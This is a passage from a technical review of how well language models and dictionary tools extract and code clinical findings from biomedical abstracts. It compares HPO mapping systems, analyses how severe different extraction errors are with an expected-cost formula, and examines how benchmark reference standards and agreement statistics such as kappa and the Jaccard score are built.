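GPT-4o's accuracy on the 1,820 disease-summary terms rose from 62.3% to 90.3%, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo also reached 90.3%. GPT-4o-mini, a much smaller model, rose from 13.2% to 70.6%, about the same as taking the closest vector without a language model (70.3%).

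The larger models corrected errors made by the vector search. For "bilateral foot drop", a weakness in lifting the front of both feet, the closest vector was "bilateral clubfoot", a deformity present from birth. For "mild ptosis", a drooping eyelid, it was "mild fever". In both cases the right term was further down the list, and the language model chose it. The model can't choose the right term if the search leaves it off the list.

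The 90.3% applies only to coding, since the phrases were supplied in advance. An expert had already removed about 200 that were vague or malformed, and 438 of the rest matched an HPO name exactly, whereas abstracts are less tidy. Song and colleagues ran a more elaborate lookup with GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, on phrases from several collections, including a corrected version of the 228 abstracts. It chose the right code 85.7% of the time on the phrases from the abstracts.

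Their results by wording are more informative than the average. Across all the collections, accuracy was 99.9% for phrases with exactly the same words as an HPO name, and 58.1% for phrases that shared no word with any name for the right concept. Replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with Claude Opus 5 or DeepSeek V4 changed the overall result by less than one percentage point, so a better model may not be enough to solve the problem of unusual wording. However, the system received each phrase without its sentence, and the rest of the abstract would probably settle some doubtful cases.

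### Five models with and without lookup

Larsen and colleagues gave five models an HPO search tool. A model could enter any phrase, receive the 15 best matches and search again with different words. The team compared the models with and without the tool on the four artificial clinic notes described earlier. The comparison included more than 2,000 runs, and a clinical geneticist judged the output.

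Averaged over the five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, F1 rose from 0.46 to 0.72 and precision from 56% to 90%. Mapping errors fell from 40.9% to 7.8%.

| Model | F1 from memory | F1 with lookup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Average of all five | 0.46 | 0.72 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's mapping error rate fell from 19.2% to 0.04%. Qwen3 30B, which a hospital can run on its own computers, also improved greatly but was still the weakest model.

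Lookup helped much less with inferred features, raising F1 from 0.20 to only 0.34, though the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.53. A search tool can supply a feature's code only after the model has identified the feature. Omissions also remained common overall. An F1 of 0.72 with a precision of 90% implies a recall of roughly 60%, so about two in five expected features were still missing or wrong. For comparison, the team ran the extraction tool built into Epic, a widely used hospital record system. It was precise but missed far more features, and found only 2.4% of the inferred ones.

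The two thousand runs covered only four notes. They show how consistent each model is on those notes and make the averages for them precise, but they can't show how scores would vary over a few hundred different texts. The notes were also unusually thorough, in the style of a university genetics clinic, and each was about one patient. Abstracts are shorter, leave out most normal findings and may report on a group, so the figure of 0.72 should not be expected to hold for them, and the score could be higher or lower.

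The benefit of lookup probably carries over to abstracts. It was large and appeared in all five models, and its cause has little to do with the kind of text, since the code for ataxia is equally hard to recall whether the word comes from a clinic note or a journal.

### Later results on the same abstracts

Tao and colleagues built AutoPCR, which uses a language model only for doubtful cases. Conventional language software first picks out candidate phrases and splits combined ones, so that "hearing loss of conductive, sensorineural, or mixed type" becomes three findings. A vector search then compares each phrase with the HPO. If the best similarity is at least 0.95, AutoPCR accepts that term without using the model. Between 0.85 and 0.95, it gives the model up to five candidate terms and keeps the answer only if the model rates its confidence as high. It drops phrases whose best similarity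 is below 0.85.

*UMCR* (Lamarche and Zouag, 2026) took the opposite approach and gave the model more freedom. The system makes the model inspect a term's parents, children and siblings before it chooses a code, with about five tool calls per phrase. It was tested on the same abstracts but with an older version of the annotations, so the two columns below are not comparable. All scores are F1 per mention, and a match required the exact code for a piece of text overlapping the annotated text.

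| System | How it works | Tao and colleagues, corrected annotations | Lamarche and Zouag, older annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastHPOCR | Dictionary with many word variants | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| AutoPCR | Vector search, language model for doubtful cases | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| PhenoTagger | Dictionary and trained tagger | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| UMCR | Language model explores the hierarchy | not tested | 0.60 |
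| REAL | Language model finds phrases, then chooses from a short list | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Plain prompt | Language model from memory | 0.10 | not tested |

The plain prompt ran on GPT-4o-mini, so a larger model would have scored higher than 0.10. The three systems in the right-hand column that use a language model all ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a small model from 2026.

FastHPOCR, a dictionary-based tool, ranks first in both columns. Its developers used GPT-4 to generate groups of equivalent words, but the tool doesn't need a language model to process an abstract. Tao and colleagues suspect that it has an unfair advantage because its developers also corrected the annotations. It also ranks first on the older annotations, though its lead developer worked on those too.

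I would be wrong to conclude from this that language models add nothing.

On 184 phrases that combine several findings, from these abstracts and two other collections, AutoPCR found 45% of the right answers and FastHPOCR found 9%. Across eleven collections with different vocabularies and kinds of text, UMCR averaged 0.51 and FastHPOCR 0.31. On the abstracts alone, however, the language model made little difference to AutoPCR, which still scored 0.81 without it. Researchers mostly use standard terms in abstracts, which a good dictionary already contains.

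The 228 abstracts also cover only about 2.4% of the HPO's abnormality concepts, as Liu, Nishida and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts*. A high score on them therefore reveals little about how well a system recognises rare features. Some of the expected answers are debatable too. In one abstract, the annotators coded the phrase "melanin pigment synthesis in the hair, skin, and eyes" as generalised hypopigmentation (pale colouring all over). The rest of the abstract supports that reading, but a system that matches only the phrase will miss it.

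### When a broader term is an error

In an example from Song and colleagues, the text described homocysteine, an amino acid in the blood, as "persistently elevated". The language model first chose "Abnormal circulating homocysteine concentration", which is true but omits whether the level was high or low. The system found the right code, the more specific one for a high level, after a further step that gave the model information on how the two terms were related.

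Researchers disagree about how to score such answers. Larsen and colleagues accepted a parent or child of the expected term as correct, so their F1 scores reflect a looser standard than those in the table above. *Overview of CHIP 2026 Shared Task 1* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest on full papers that accepted only the exact code. Other researchers give partial credit for nearby terms. *Frontier LLM-based agents can overcome the ontology curation bottleneck for natural phenotypes* (2026) reports that, on traits from evolutionary biology, AI agents came as close to human curators as the curators came to one another. Because this comparison gave partial credit, it doesn't show that the agents chose the same codes as the curators.

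Whether the parent term does any harm depends on what the user wants to know. It doesn't affect a count of patients with any abnormal homocysteine level, but a search for high levels will miss the patient, just as if the finding had been left out. A curator who has the original sentence can correct the code in seconds.

Coarse coding does more harm when a geneticist is trying to diagnose a child. *AI-Guided Systems Neurogenomics in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* warns that it weakens the ranking of gene variants. Many matching programs weight a feature by its rarity, often as −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of diseases that have the feature. Suppose a specific feature occurs in 1 disease in 1,000 and its broader parent in 1 in 8. The specific code then has a weight of about 10 and the parent a weight of 3, so the broad code is much less useful for telling diseases apart.

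Recording a term that is too narrow is worse than recording one that is too broad. If an abstract mentions only "sleep disturbance" and the system records insomnia, it has added a claim that is not in the abstract, and the patient may sleep too much. A scoring rule that accepts both parent and child terms treats this error the same as a loss of detail. Reporting exact matches, broader terms and narrower terms separately would be more useful.

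Sometimes the broader term is the right answer, because the abstract is vague or the HPO has nothing more specific. Tao and colleagues cite the phrase "raised choline levels in the white matter", a brain scan finding that annotators had coded as abnormal white matter structure because there was no exact term. Tao and colleagues object that once annotators may use any broader term, they choose among them by personal habit. Storing the original phrase with the code avoids most of this problem, since a curator can assign a better code when the HPO adds one.

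## Which errors do the most harm

The severity of an error is the damage it does to a decision if nobody corrects it. F1 does not account for severity, so two systems with the same F1 can do very different amounts of harm. For example, recording a fever of 38.9 °C as 38.8 °C changes no decision, but recording a negative HIV test as positive could change several.

### Severity, frequency and detectability

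An error's frequency, its severity and how easily it is noticed can vary independently, so failure mode, effects and criticality analysis, a method engineers use to predict how a system will go wrong, scores occurrence, severity and detectability separately. *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to summaries of hospital stays. Reviewers tried the adapted method's five-point scales on 36 summaries that gpt-oss-120b had written about four patients, and by the second round they agreed well on severity and detectability. Four patients is a small sample, but the result suggests that people can grade severity consistently when the scale is explicit.

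How often an error occurs is a poor guide to how much harm it does. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), a report by the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), compares two examples. Software that looks for duplicate reports in a huge database will always miss some, with little or no effect on patients. Late detection of a very serious side effect in a widely used drug is rare, but it could be disastrous.

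The harm an error does also depends on how many people it affects. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) rate an error as "major" if it could kill one patient and "catastrophic" if it could kill several. A wrong entry in a disease database could affect anyone whose doctor searches it, while a wrong value in hospital notes mostly endangers the patient they describe.

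### What an error costs each user

For a drug-safety team, the worst error is usually a missed adverse reaction, but its severity depends on what the team already knows. If only three abstracts describe liver failure after a new drug, missing one loses a third of the published evidence. It matters far less if the team misses the five-hundredth report of a well-known rash. False alarms take time because someone has to read each abstract, and many of them take a lot of time. In studies of drug interactions and safety signals, Kim and colleagues found that models with high recall often raised many false alarms.

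In a curated database, a false link between a disease and a feature does more harm than a missing one. Suppose the literature describes four patients with a rare disease, none of whom had seizures. If a system wrongly records seizures in one of them, the database will show seizures in 25% of patients. Diagnostic software may then rank this disease too high for a child with seizures.

For a systematic reviewer, the harm from a wrong outcome figure depends on the size and direction of the error. If 10 of 100 treated patients and 20 of 100 untreated patients died, the relative risk of death is 0.5. Recording 11 deaths in the treated group instead of 10 gives 0.55, and the treatment still looks effective. Swapping the two groups' death counts gives 2.0, which makes the treatment appear to double the risk of death.

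Other trials in the review may dilute the error, though often not by much. *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* followed retracted trials into 4,095 meta-analyses, which pool the results of several trials. In the typical meta-analysis, one trial in six had been retracted. Retraction is a different problem from misreading, but the figure shows how much a pooled result can depend on one trial.

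Studies of human extraction suggest that many wrong figures do not change the conclusion. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* describes a check of 42 reviews in which every data-handling error changed a summary result, but none changed a review's conclusions. *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses* reports that one large investigation could not exactly reproduce 42% of meta-analyses, but fewer than 10% differed meaningfully. However, *A Verification Report of Three Meta‐Analyses in Transcranial Direct‐Current Stimulation—Motor Learning Research* cites earlier work in which four of eight recalculated results lost their statistical significance.

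Clinicians are most vulnerable to errors that reverse a result or change its grade. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* gives the example of a summary that changed a patient's "moderate" narrowing of a heart valve to "severe". Doctors often just monitor moderate narrowing, but severe narrowing can be a reason to replace the valve. Asgari and colleagues were most concerned about reversed negations, because a reader without the original conversation can't tell whether the statement is true. A clinician reading a database record without the source abstract has the same problem.

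### Following one error to a patient

Suppose an abstract describes a woman whose liver failed six weeks after she started a new drug, and reports that tests for viral hepatitis were negative. The negative result makes viral hepatitis, a common alternative explanation, less likely. If a model records the tests as positive, the error could lead to harm in four steps.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
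| The model reverses the test result. | Documented in other text: 56 of the 191 hallucinations that Asgari and colleagues found in consultation notes involved negation. |
| A safety assessor blames the virus for the liver failure. | Reasoned: CIOMS describes alternative explanations as central to judging whether a drug caused an event. |
| The case doesn't count towards a safety signal, and the warning comes later. | Reasoned: CIOMS names missed and delayed signals as a risk of poor AI output, but doesn't trace one to an error like this. |
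| Doctors keep prescribing the drug, and another patient's liver fails. | Reasoned. |

A single reversed result will usually do no harm, because the assessor will open the abstract or enough other cases will arrive to raise the alarm anyway. When it does cause harm, the harm could be fatal.

### A formula for expected cost

To compare systems, multiply the number of errors of each kind by the cost of one such error, and add up the results:

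Expected cost = *n*₁*c*₁ + *n*₂*c*₂ + …

Here *n* is the number of errors of one kind and *c* is the harm each one does. Suppose a drug-safety team must screen 10,000 abstracts, of which 200 contain a reportable case. System A has a recall of 95% and a precision of 50%. It finds 190 cases, misses 10 and wrongly flags 190 other abstracts, which someone then has to read. System B has a recall of 80% and a precision of 80%, so it misses 40 cases and wrongly flags 40 abstracts.

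If a missed case does *M* times as much harm as a needless read, the total harm, measured in needless reads, is 10*M* + 190 for System A and 40*M* + 40 for System B. The two totals are equal when *M* is 5. A third option is to read all 10,000 abstracts, which means 9,800 needless reads but no missed cases if the readers make no mistakes.

| Cost of a missed case, in needless reads | System A | System B | Read everything |
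|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 80 | 9,800 |
| 5 | 240 | 240 | 9,800 |
| 50 | 690 | 2,040 | 9,800 |
| 1,000 | 10,190 | 40,040 | 9,800 |

System B has the higher F1, 0.80 against 0.66, but System A is the better choice when missing a case is worse than five needless reads. CIOMS notes that F1 gives both kinds of error equal weight, and recommends balancing precision and recall according to the actual consequences of each kind.

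Reading every abstract becomes the best option once missing a case is considered worse than 961 needless reads. At two minutes per abstract, those reads take about 32 hours. A team might well spend 32 hours to find an early report of fatal liver failure, but not another report of a known rash. It therefore makes sense to set *M* higher for new drugs and serious reactions instead of using one value for every case.

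The formula can also account for how often errors are caught. If *u* is the share of errors that nobody catches in time, the harm from each kind of error is *n* × *u* × *c*. If reviewers catch 90 of 100 wrong values in time, those 100 do as much harm as ten that nobody catches, leaving aside the work of correcting them.

### A test that graded errors as minor or major

In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026) graded errors by their likely effect on a systematic review. In May and June 2024, they gave three models the full text of 36 studies used for a Japanese guideline on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each model extracted 14 background items per study, such as study design and patient characteristics, and a total of 208 outcome items, such as deaths. The team ran the extraction three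 times, and two reviewers compared the output with data that people had extracted.

For outcomes, a major error was one that could change the result of a meta-analysis, such as a wrong number of deaths, and a minor error was something like a rounding mistake. These are the average shares of items without any error:

| Model | Background items | Outcome items |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 81.6% | 64.4% |
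| Claude 3 Sonnet | 92.4% | 80.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.2% | 27.8% |

The gap between the columns is partly due to the grading. A background answer counted as error-free if about 80% of it was correct and complete, whereas an outcome had to have the right numbers.

At most 19.3% of outcome items for Claude 3 Sonnet, 35.6% for ChatGPT-4o and 72.2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro had major errors, since the remaining items had no error. Most of the errors were probably major, because about nine in ten in the first session were missing values rather than rounding mistakes. But missing values are easy to see in a table, and a reviewer can fill them in. The researchers did not measure how the errors affected pooled results, partly because missing values often left too little data to pool.

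Changing the prompt made little difference to scores on background items. Adding "Let's think step by step" moved them by less than 1.5 percentage points, and asking the model to review and improve its answer raised them by 1 to 3.5 points. The exception was outcomes, where the review prompt raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 27.8% to 63.0%.

The figures don't transfer directly to abstracts. Outcome data in a full paper may be spread over several tables, time points and subgroups, while an abstract usually gives the main result in a sentence or two, so models should miss fewer of the outcomes that an abstract reports. But abstracts leave out many of the items a reviewer wants, and models may give false answers for those items. In *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, which also used full papers, 5.2% of the model's answers were false, and false answers were more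 frequent when the paper didn't report the item.

Newer models seem to make milder errors. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini Pro 3 on orthopaedic papers, and most faulty answers only lacked a detail, such as the range around an average. The researchers judged that these gaps would not affect how readers interpreted the results. Some errors look more serious, such as assigning a surgical technique to a patient's first operation when it was used in the repeat operation.

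### How clinicians have rated errors

The other ratings come from patient records and conversations. Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 write 450 notes from transcripts of 25 consultations, using 18 set-ups. Doctors checked every sentence and called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. They rated 84 of the 191 hallucinations (44%) and 286 of the 1,712 omissions (17%) as major.

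A single hallucination was therefore more dangerous than a single omission, but there were 3.4 times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. Omissions would have done more harm in total unless each major hallucination did at least 3.4 times as much harm as a major omission.

Prompts had more effect in this study than in the sepsis test. Across one series of set-ups, rewriting the instructions cut major omissions from 61 to 0 per 25 notes, but hallucinations only from 4 to 3. A set-up that first broke the transcript into a list of facts had 25 major hallucinations, compared with 4 in one that wrote the note directly, so splitting extraction into more steps does not necessarily make it safer.

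A Japanese hospital used the same definition of "major" in *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*. Ten of 19 hallucinations were major, including five of the six outright fabrications. The only omission was also major. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), a cancer specialist reviewed 78 answers that an automatic grader had marked wrong. Fifteen were correct, 15 contained insignificant errors and 48 (about 3% of all 1,664 answers) contained clinically significant errors.

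By contrast, in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, which tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, reviewers rated the average error as having little potential for harm. But the average can be low even when a few errors are dangerous. The share of serious errors also depends on the task, because an error in the answer to a specific clinical question is more likely to matter than one in a random sentence from a long note.

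In *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk*, Llama-3.3-70B summarised interviews about symptoms, and 2.7% of its reports contained invented statements that affected the patient's score. Most of these claimed that a symptom was distressing or disrupted daily life. The interviewee had not said so, but the scoring instructions mentioned both distress and disruption. Similarly, a schema with a field for seizures could lead a model to report seizures that are not in the abstract.

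### Are omissions worse than unsupported findings?

People who consider omissions worse usually argue that they are more common, that nobody notices them and that each one costs more.

Omissions are more common than false findings in most of these studies. Physicians who commented on AI summaries of patient charts also reported missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations. But the programs in *MedError* produced more false findings than omissions.

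Which errors go unnoticed depends on how the output is used. In drug-safety screening, a person reads the abstracts that the system flags and can reject false alarms, but never sees the cases that the system missed. If the output goes directly into a published database, nobody checks the false findings either. These may be harder to spot than omissions, because an empty field at least shows that something could be missing.

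Which error does more harm also depends on how the data are used. A missed case can delay a drug warning, while a false alarm that someone checks wastes a few minutes. In a database, an omission often leaves users no worse off than if nobody had processed the abstract, and the next paper on the disease may fill the gap. But a false link adds a claim that isn't based on any patient, and other researchers may copy it. Withdrawing bad data doesn't reliably stop its use. In the study of retracted trials, 38% of the 847 affected reviews appeared after at least one of their trials had been retracted.

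The argument therefore holds for surveillance with human review, but it is much weaker for a database that publishes directly. CIOMS applies the same reasoning to duplicate reports. Software can flag doubtful pairs freely if a person reviews each one, but it should be stricter if it removes duplicates automatically. A database that publishes directly should likewise favour precision and omit doubtful findings rather than record them as "absent".

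### Repeated and scattered errors

Two sets of records with the same number of errors can distort the totals by different amounts. Suppose 1,000 case-report abstracts all state whether the patient had a fever, and 300 of the patients did. A curator who gets a random 5% wrong misses 15 fevers and adds 35 false ones, for a total of 320, or 32% instead of the true 30%. The errors only partly cancel because more patients had no fever than had one.

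Now suppose a model reads everything correctly except the word "afebrile", which it always records as a fever. If 50 abstracts use the word, the model also makes 50 errors and is 95% accurate. But every error adds a false fever, so the model records fever in 350 abstracts, or 35%.

The distortion is far worse if the errors cluster. Suppose all 50 "afebrile" abstracts are among 100 about the same disease, and 30 of those 100 patients really had a fever. The model would record fever in 80% of them, and the curator in about 32%.

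The same applies to averages of measurements. If each value has a scattered error, centred on zero with a standard deviation of *s*, the error in the average of *n* values is typically about *s*/√*n*, or one hundredth of *s* for 10,000 records. But if a model makes every value too high by *b*, the average is also too high by *b*, however many records there are.

Models tend to make errors in particular places. In *Who Fails Where?* (2026), gpt-oss-20b extracted data from ultrasound reports on endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere. It got 97.3% of dates and 92.7% of numbers right, and its errors were concentrated in free text and categories. People also make errors that aren't random. A common human error in the study was to read a three-dimensional measurement correctly but fail to split it across the three fields provided.

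Repeating a question exposes only some of a model's errors. The Finnish researchers asked each question in two wordings, and only 16 pairs had one correct answer and one that was wrong in a clinically significant way. This suggests that for at least 32 of the 48 significant errors, the answer to the other wording was also wrong. Outcome data in the sepsis test varied much more. Only 45% to 66% of each model's outputs were consistent across the three sessions, so a second run would have revealed many doubtful values.

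Agreement between runs doesn't make an answer correct, as GPT-4's consistent miscoding of Angelman's syndrome shows. *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline* measured the reliability of Llama 3-70B by how often ten consecutive extractions gave the same answer, so a model that always misread "afebrile" would get a perfect score. Two databases that use the same model may also agree because they share its mistakes, so neither can independently confirm the other.

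Repeated errors are at least easier to repair. Once someone notices the problem with "afebrile", the team can search for that word, find every affected abstract and process them again. A curator's random slips share no such feature, so someone has to find them one at a time.

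## How accuracy is measured

Researchers count a system's errors by comparing its output with a reference standard, a set of answers treated as correct. People write these answers, so some are missing or debatable. The score also depends on the rule for deciding whether two answers match, so the same output can score poorly under one rule and well under another.

### Building a reference standard

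BC5CDR, the collection made for the BioCreative V contest, is a good example of the usual method. Li, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *BioCreative V CDR task corpus*, describe how a team marked every disease and chemical in 1,500 PubMed abstracts:

1. Annotators tried out draft guidelines on 100 abstracts. The team discussed the disagreements and revised the guidelines.
2. Software marked likely diseases and chemicals in advance to save time.
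3. Two people with medical training worked through each abstract independently, correcting the marks and choosing a MeSH code for each mention.
4. A third, senior annotator settled the differences (adjudication).

A second annotator is worth adding because people overlook mentions. About half of the disagreements arose because one annotator had missed a mention that the other had marked. If both miss a mention, it is left out of the reference standard, and a system that correctly extracts it is scored as making an error.

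The software's suggestions could also sway the annotators. Islamaj Doğan and Lu (2012), in *An improved corpus of disease mentions in PubMed citations*, checked for this in NCBI Disease, an older collection built similarly. Annotators kept only 1,750 of the software's 3,295 suggestions unchanged and added 3,605 mentions, so they were clearly not just accepting the suggestions. However, they might check a better program's suggestions less carefully.

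Many annotation choices have no right answer until the guidelines set one. The NCBI annotators marked all of "insulin-dependent diabetes mellitus" rather than just "diabetes", skipped general words such as "syndrome", and included a patient's sex only where it defines a form of the disease, as in "male breast cancer". A tagger trained on the collection learns these conventions, but a prompted model can follow them only if the prompt explains them. This is probably one reason prompted models score lower than trained taggers on tests that require exact matches.

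### What the main collections leave out

| Collection | Text | What annotators marked | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI Disease | 793 abstracts, about 91% from before 2000 | Disease names and their codes | Whether the patient has the disease, test values |
| BC5CDR | 1,500 abstracts, 1968 to 2016 | Diseases and chemicals with codes, and links between them | Whether the patient has the disease, test values |
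| EBM-NLP | About 5,000 abstracts of clinical trials | Participants, treatments and outcomes | The numerical results |

None of the three benchmarks tests whether a system can record a complete finding. In one example from the NCBI guidelines, biopsies tested negative for Epstein-Barr virus and cytomegalovirus, and annotators were to mark both names as diseases. A system could therefore get a perfect score on NCBI Disease and still record infections that the patients did not have.

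The final release of the NCBI Disease corpus has 6,892 mentions of 790 diseases (*NCBI disease corpus*, 2014), and many of its abstracts are about genetics. *What Do Biomedical NER and Entity Linking Benchmarks Measure?* (Leaman, Islamaj and Lu, 2026) found that disorders caused by chemicals make up 5.8% of the disease mentions in BC5CDR but only 0.05% in NCBI Disease. A drug-safety team would therefore learn little from a high score on NCBI Disease.

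BC5CDR suits that team better because it also links chemicals to the diseases they may cause. *Chemical-induced disease relation extraction via convolutional neural network* points out that nobody had formally measured how well annotators agree on these links. The nearest available figure was 77% agreement on links between chemicals and genes. For the 100 newest abstracts, the curators dropped any they could not interpret without the full paper, so this part of the test is probably easier than a random sample.

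EBM-NLP is larger because most of its annotators were not experts. Nye, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *A Corpus with Multi-Level Annotations of Patients, Interventions and Outcomes*, recruited 579 people online, had at least three of them mark each abstract, and combined their marks statistically. Two medical students also marked 200 of these abstracts to provide the test set. The annotators did not label numerical results, which is the main gap for systematic reviewers, as *Automated tabulation of clinical trial results* (2021) notes. Researchers can therefore use EBM-NLP to test whether a system finds the word "mortality", but not whether it reads the number of deaths correctly. *EvidenceOutcomes* (2025) describes the outcomes marked in existing collections as oversimplified, and provides new outcome labels for 140 of the EBM-NLP abstracts and 500 others.

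### When two phrases count as the same

*CaseReportBench* (Zhang, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) gives "progressive muscle weakness" and "muscle weakness over 5 years" as an example of answers that score badly although the annotators don't really disagree. Suppose an abstract mentions "progressive muscle weakness over 5 years". The reference standard has the first phrase, and the system returns the second.

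| Matching rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Exact | No match, so one omission and one false finding |
| Any overlap | Match, because both include "muscle weakness" |
| Share of words | F1 of 0.50 (2 of the system's 5 words and 2 of the reference's 3) |
| Meaning, symptom only | Match |
| Meaning, with course and duration | Partial match: the system left out the worsening and added the duration |

Exact matching counts a wrong boundary as two errors. In BC5CDR, if one annotator marked "tardive dystonia" and another marked only "dystonia", this counted as two disagreements even when both chose the same code.

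Overlap is less strict, but it counts "no muscle weakness" as a match for "muscle weakness". The token set ratio, the main measure in *CaseReportBench*, has the same problem. It compares the words that two phrases share with each full phrase and keeps the highest similarity, on a scale from 0 to 100. The earlier pair of phrases about muscle weakness scores a little over 70, but the ratio is 100 whenever one phrase contains every word of the other, as "no muscle weakness" does with "muscle weakness".

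Matching by meaning avoids these problems but requires a judge, either a person or another model, and a decision about how strict to be. *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026) used strict, medium and lenient versions of its matching rule. In *From archive to resource* (2026), the grader could mark an answer as partially correct, for instance "Oral" where the reference had "Oral Gavage" (feeding through a tube into the stomach), but the score counted such answers as fully correct. If 70 of 100 answers are right, 20 partially right and 10 wrong, precision is 90% under that rule and 70% under a strict one, so readers need to see both figures.

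Scoring each part of a finding separately would be better for medical records. The system in the example would then get full marks for the symptom and for its presence, and the disagreement would be limited to its course and duration.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two people who approve items at random will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the two agree, and *p*ₑ is the share expected if each approved the same number of items but picked them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

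Reichenpfader and colleagues had two reviewers judge whether each of the 53 questions in their sarcoma schema was clear:

| | Second reviewer approved | Second reviewer rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer approved | 36 | 3 | 39 |
| First reviewer rejected | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Total | 50 | 3 | 53 |

- Observed agreement: 36/53 = 0.679
- Expected agreement: (39/53 × 50/53) + (14/53 × 3/53) = 0.709
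- Kappa: (0.679 − 0.709) / (1 − 0.709) = −0.10

The reviewers agreed on 67.9% of the questions, slightly less than expected by chance. Both approved all 36 questions they agreed on. Each of the other 17 was unclear to one reviewer and acceptable to the other, so the ratings are not a reliable guide to which questions to rewrite.

The minus sign doesn't mean the reviewers held opposite views. Chance alone would produce about 38 agreements, only two more than they had. If the second reviewer had rejected three questions at random, there would still be a 39% chance that the first reviewer had approved all three.

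Kappa can also be low when raw agreement is high. The same reviewers agreed on the relevance of 46 of the 53 questions (86.8%), but kappa was 0.29 because they rated nearly every question relevant and would have agreed on 81% by chance. The same can happen in extraction. Most fields are empty for most abstracts, so two annotators can agree on nearly every field without agreeing on a single finding. It is therefore best to publish the full table of ratings along with kappa.

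In EBM-NLP, kappa between two medical students ranged from 0.62 for outcomes to 0.71 for participants. When three medical professionals added more detailed labels, kappa was lower, between 0.50 and 0.59. Most disagreements in the collection were about how much text to mark.

Kappa doesn't work well for measuring agreement on phrases marked in free text, because it requires a count of the phrases that neither annotator marked, and there is no natural way to count them. Li and colleagues instead divided the number of identical marks by the total number of distinct marks made by either annotator. This ratio, the Jaccard score, was 0.875 for diseases and 0.960 for chemicals. *DNorm* gives a similar agreement figure, 87.5%, for NCBI Disease.

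The F1 equivalent of a Jaccard score *J* is 2*J* / (1 + *J*), so 0.875 becomes 0.93. A system with an F1 of 0.93 under the same matching rule would agree with the reference about as well as two trained people agreed with each other before adjudication. If a system scored much higher, it would be hard to tell whether it was better at reading abstracts or just at imitating the annotators' habits.

### CaseReportBench and its "hallucination" rate

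Zhang and colleagues tested five models from 2024 on 138 full case reports about inherited metabolic disorders. The models had to sort the clinical details into 14 categories, such as the nervous system, the skin, pregnancy, patient history, and laboratory and imaging results.

Two rare-disease specialists first did the same work independently. Their answers had an average token set ratio of 74.7, and 48.9% were identical, but only 0.7% were identical for patient history. They also categorized findings differently. For example, a heart tracing could go under either the heart or laboratory and imaging results. The specialists and one of the researchers then discussed the 422 answers with a ratio below 30 to produce the reference standard.

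Empty fields can inflate measured agreement. For the lymphatic system, the specialists' answers were identical in 98.6% of reports, which Zhang and colleagues describe as perfect agreement, but almost all of those answers were blank. When the comparison covered only the passages that someone had marked, the F1 was 0 for this category and between 0.18 and 0.57 for the others.

The table lists each model's scores with the prompt that gave it the highest token set ratio:

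| | Token set ratio | Identical answers | "Hallucination" rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.5 | 38.3% | 38.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 51.5 | 29.6% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.4 | 28.5% | 53.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 48.7 | 26.0% | 57.3% |
| GPT-4o | 31.1 | 4.6% | 84.9% |
| The two specialists | 74.7 | 48.9% | not measured |

Zhang and colleagues classed 85% of GPT-4o's output as hallucination, but their definition covered any extracted information that was not in the reference standard, not only invented details. If the specialists had copied "progressive muscle weakness" and GPT-4o wrote "weakness that gradually worsened", this would count as a hallucination. So would a true detail that the specialists had left out. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o's low scores are partly due to measures that penalise synonyms and rewording. They also report that it added inferences of its own, so some of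 the 85% may be real errors, but the figure doesn't show how much.

With a single prompt covering all 14 categories, nine of the ten set-ups, which included all five models, had a hallucination rate of exactly 92.86%, or 13/14. Five different models are very unlikely to invent exactly the same share of their output, so the most likely explanation is that the scoring program failed to match 13 of the 14 categories because of the output's format. This is an inference, but Zhang and colleagues do report that the single prompt often produced malformed answers, such as an "error" field in place of the requested categories.

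The same two specialists also rated Llama 3 8B's output for five of the reports on a scale from 1 to 5. Both gave it 4 overall, and 4 for trustworthiness and the accuracy of key information. It averaged 5 for conciseness, 3.5 for consistency across cases and 3 for how well it supported action. They gave the severity of its errors a 2, where lower is better, and wanted it to handle negative findings better. With the same type of prompt, the model had a "hallucination" rate of 53%. If that rate really measured invention, it is hard to reconcile with a 4 for accuracy. However, five cases are too few to show that the output is safe, and the raters had helped to write the reference standard.

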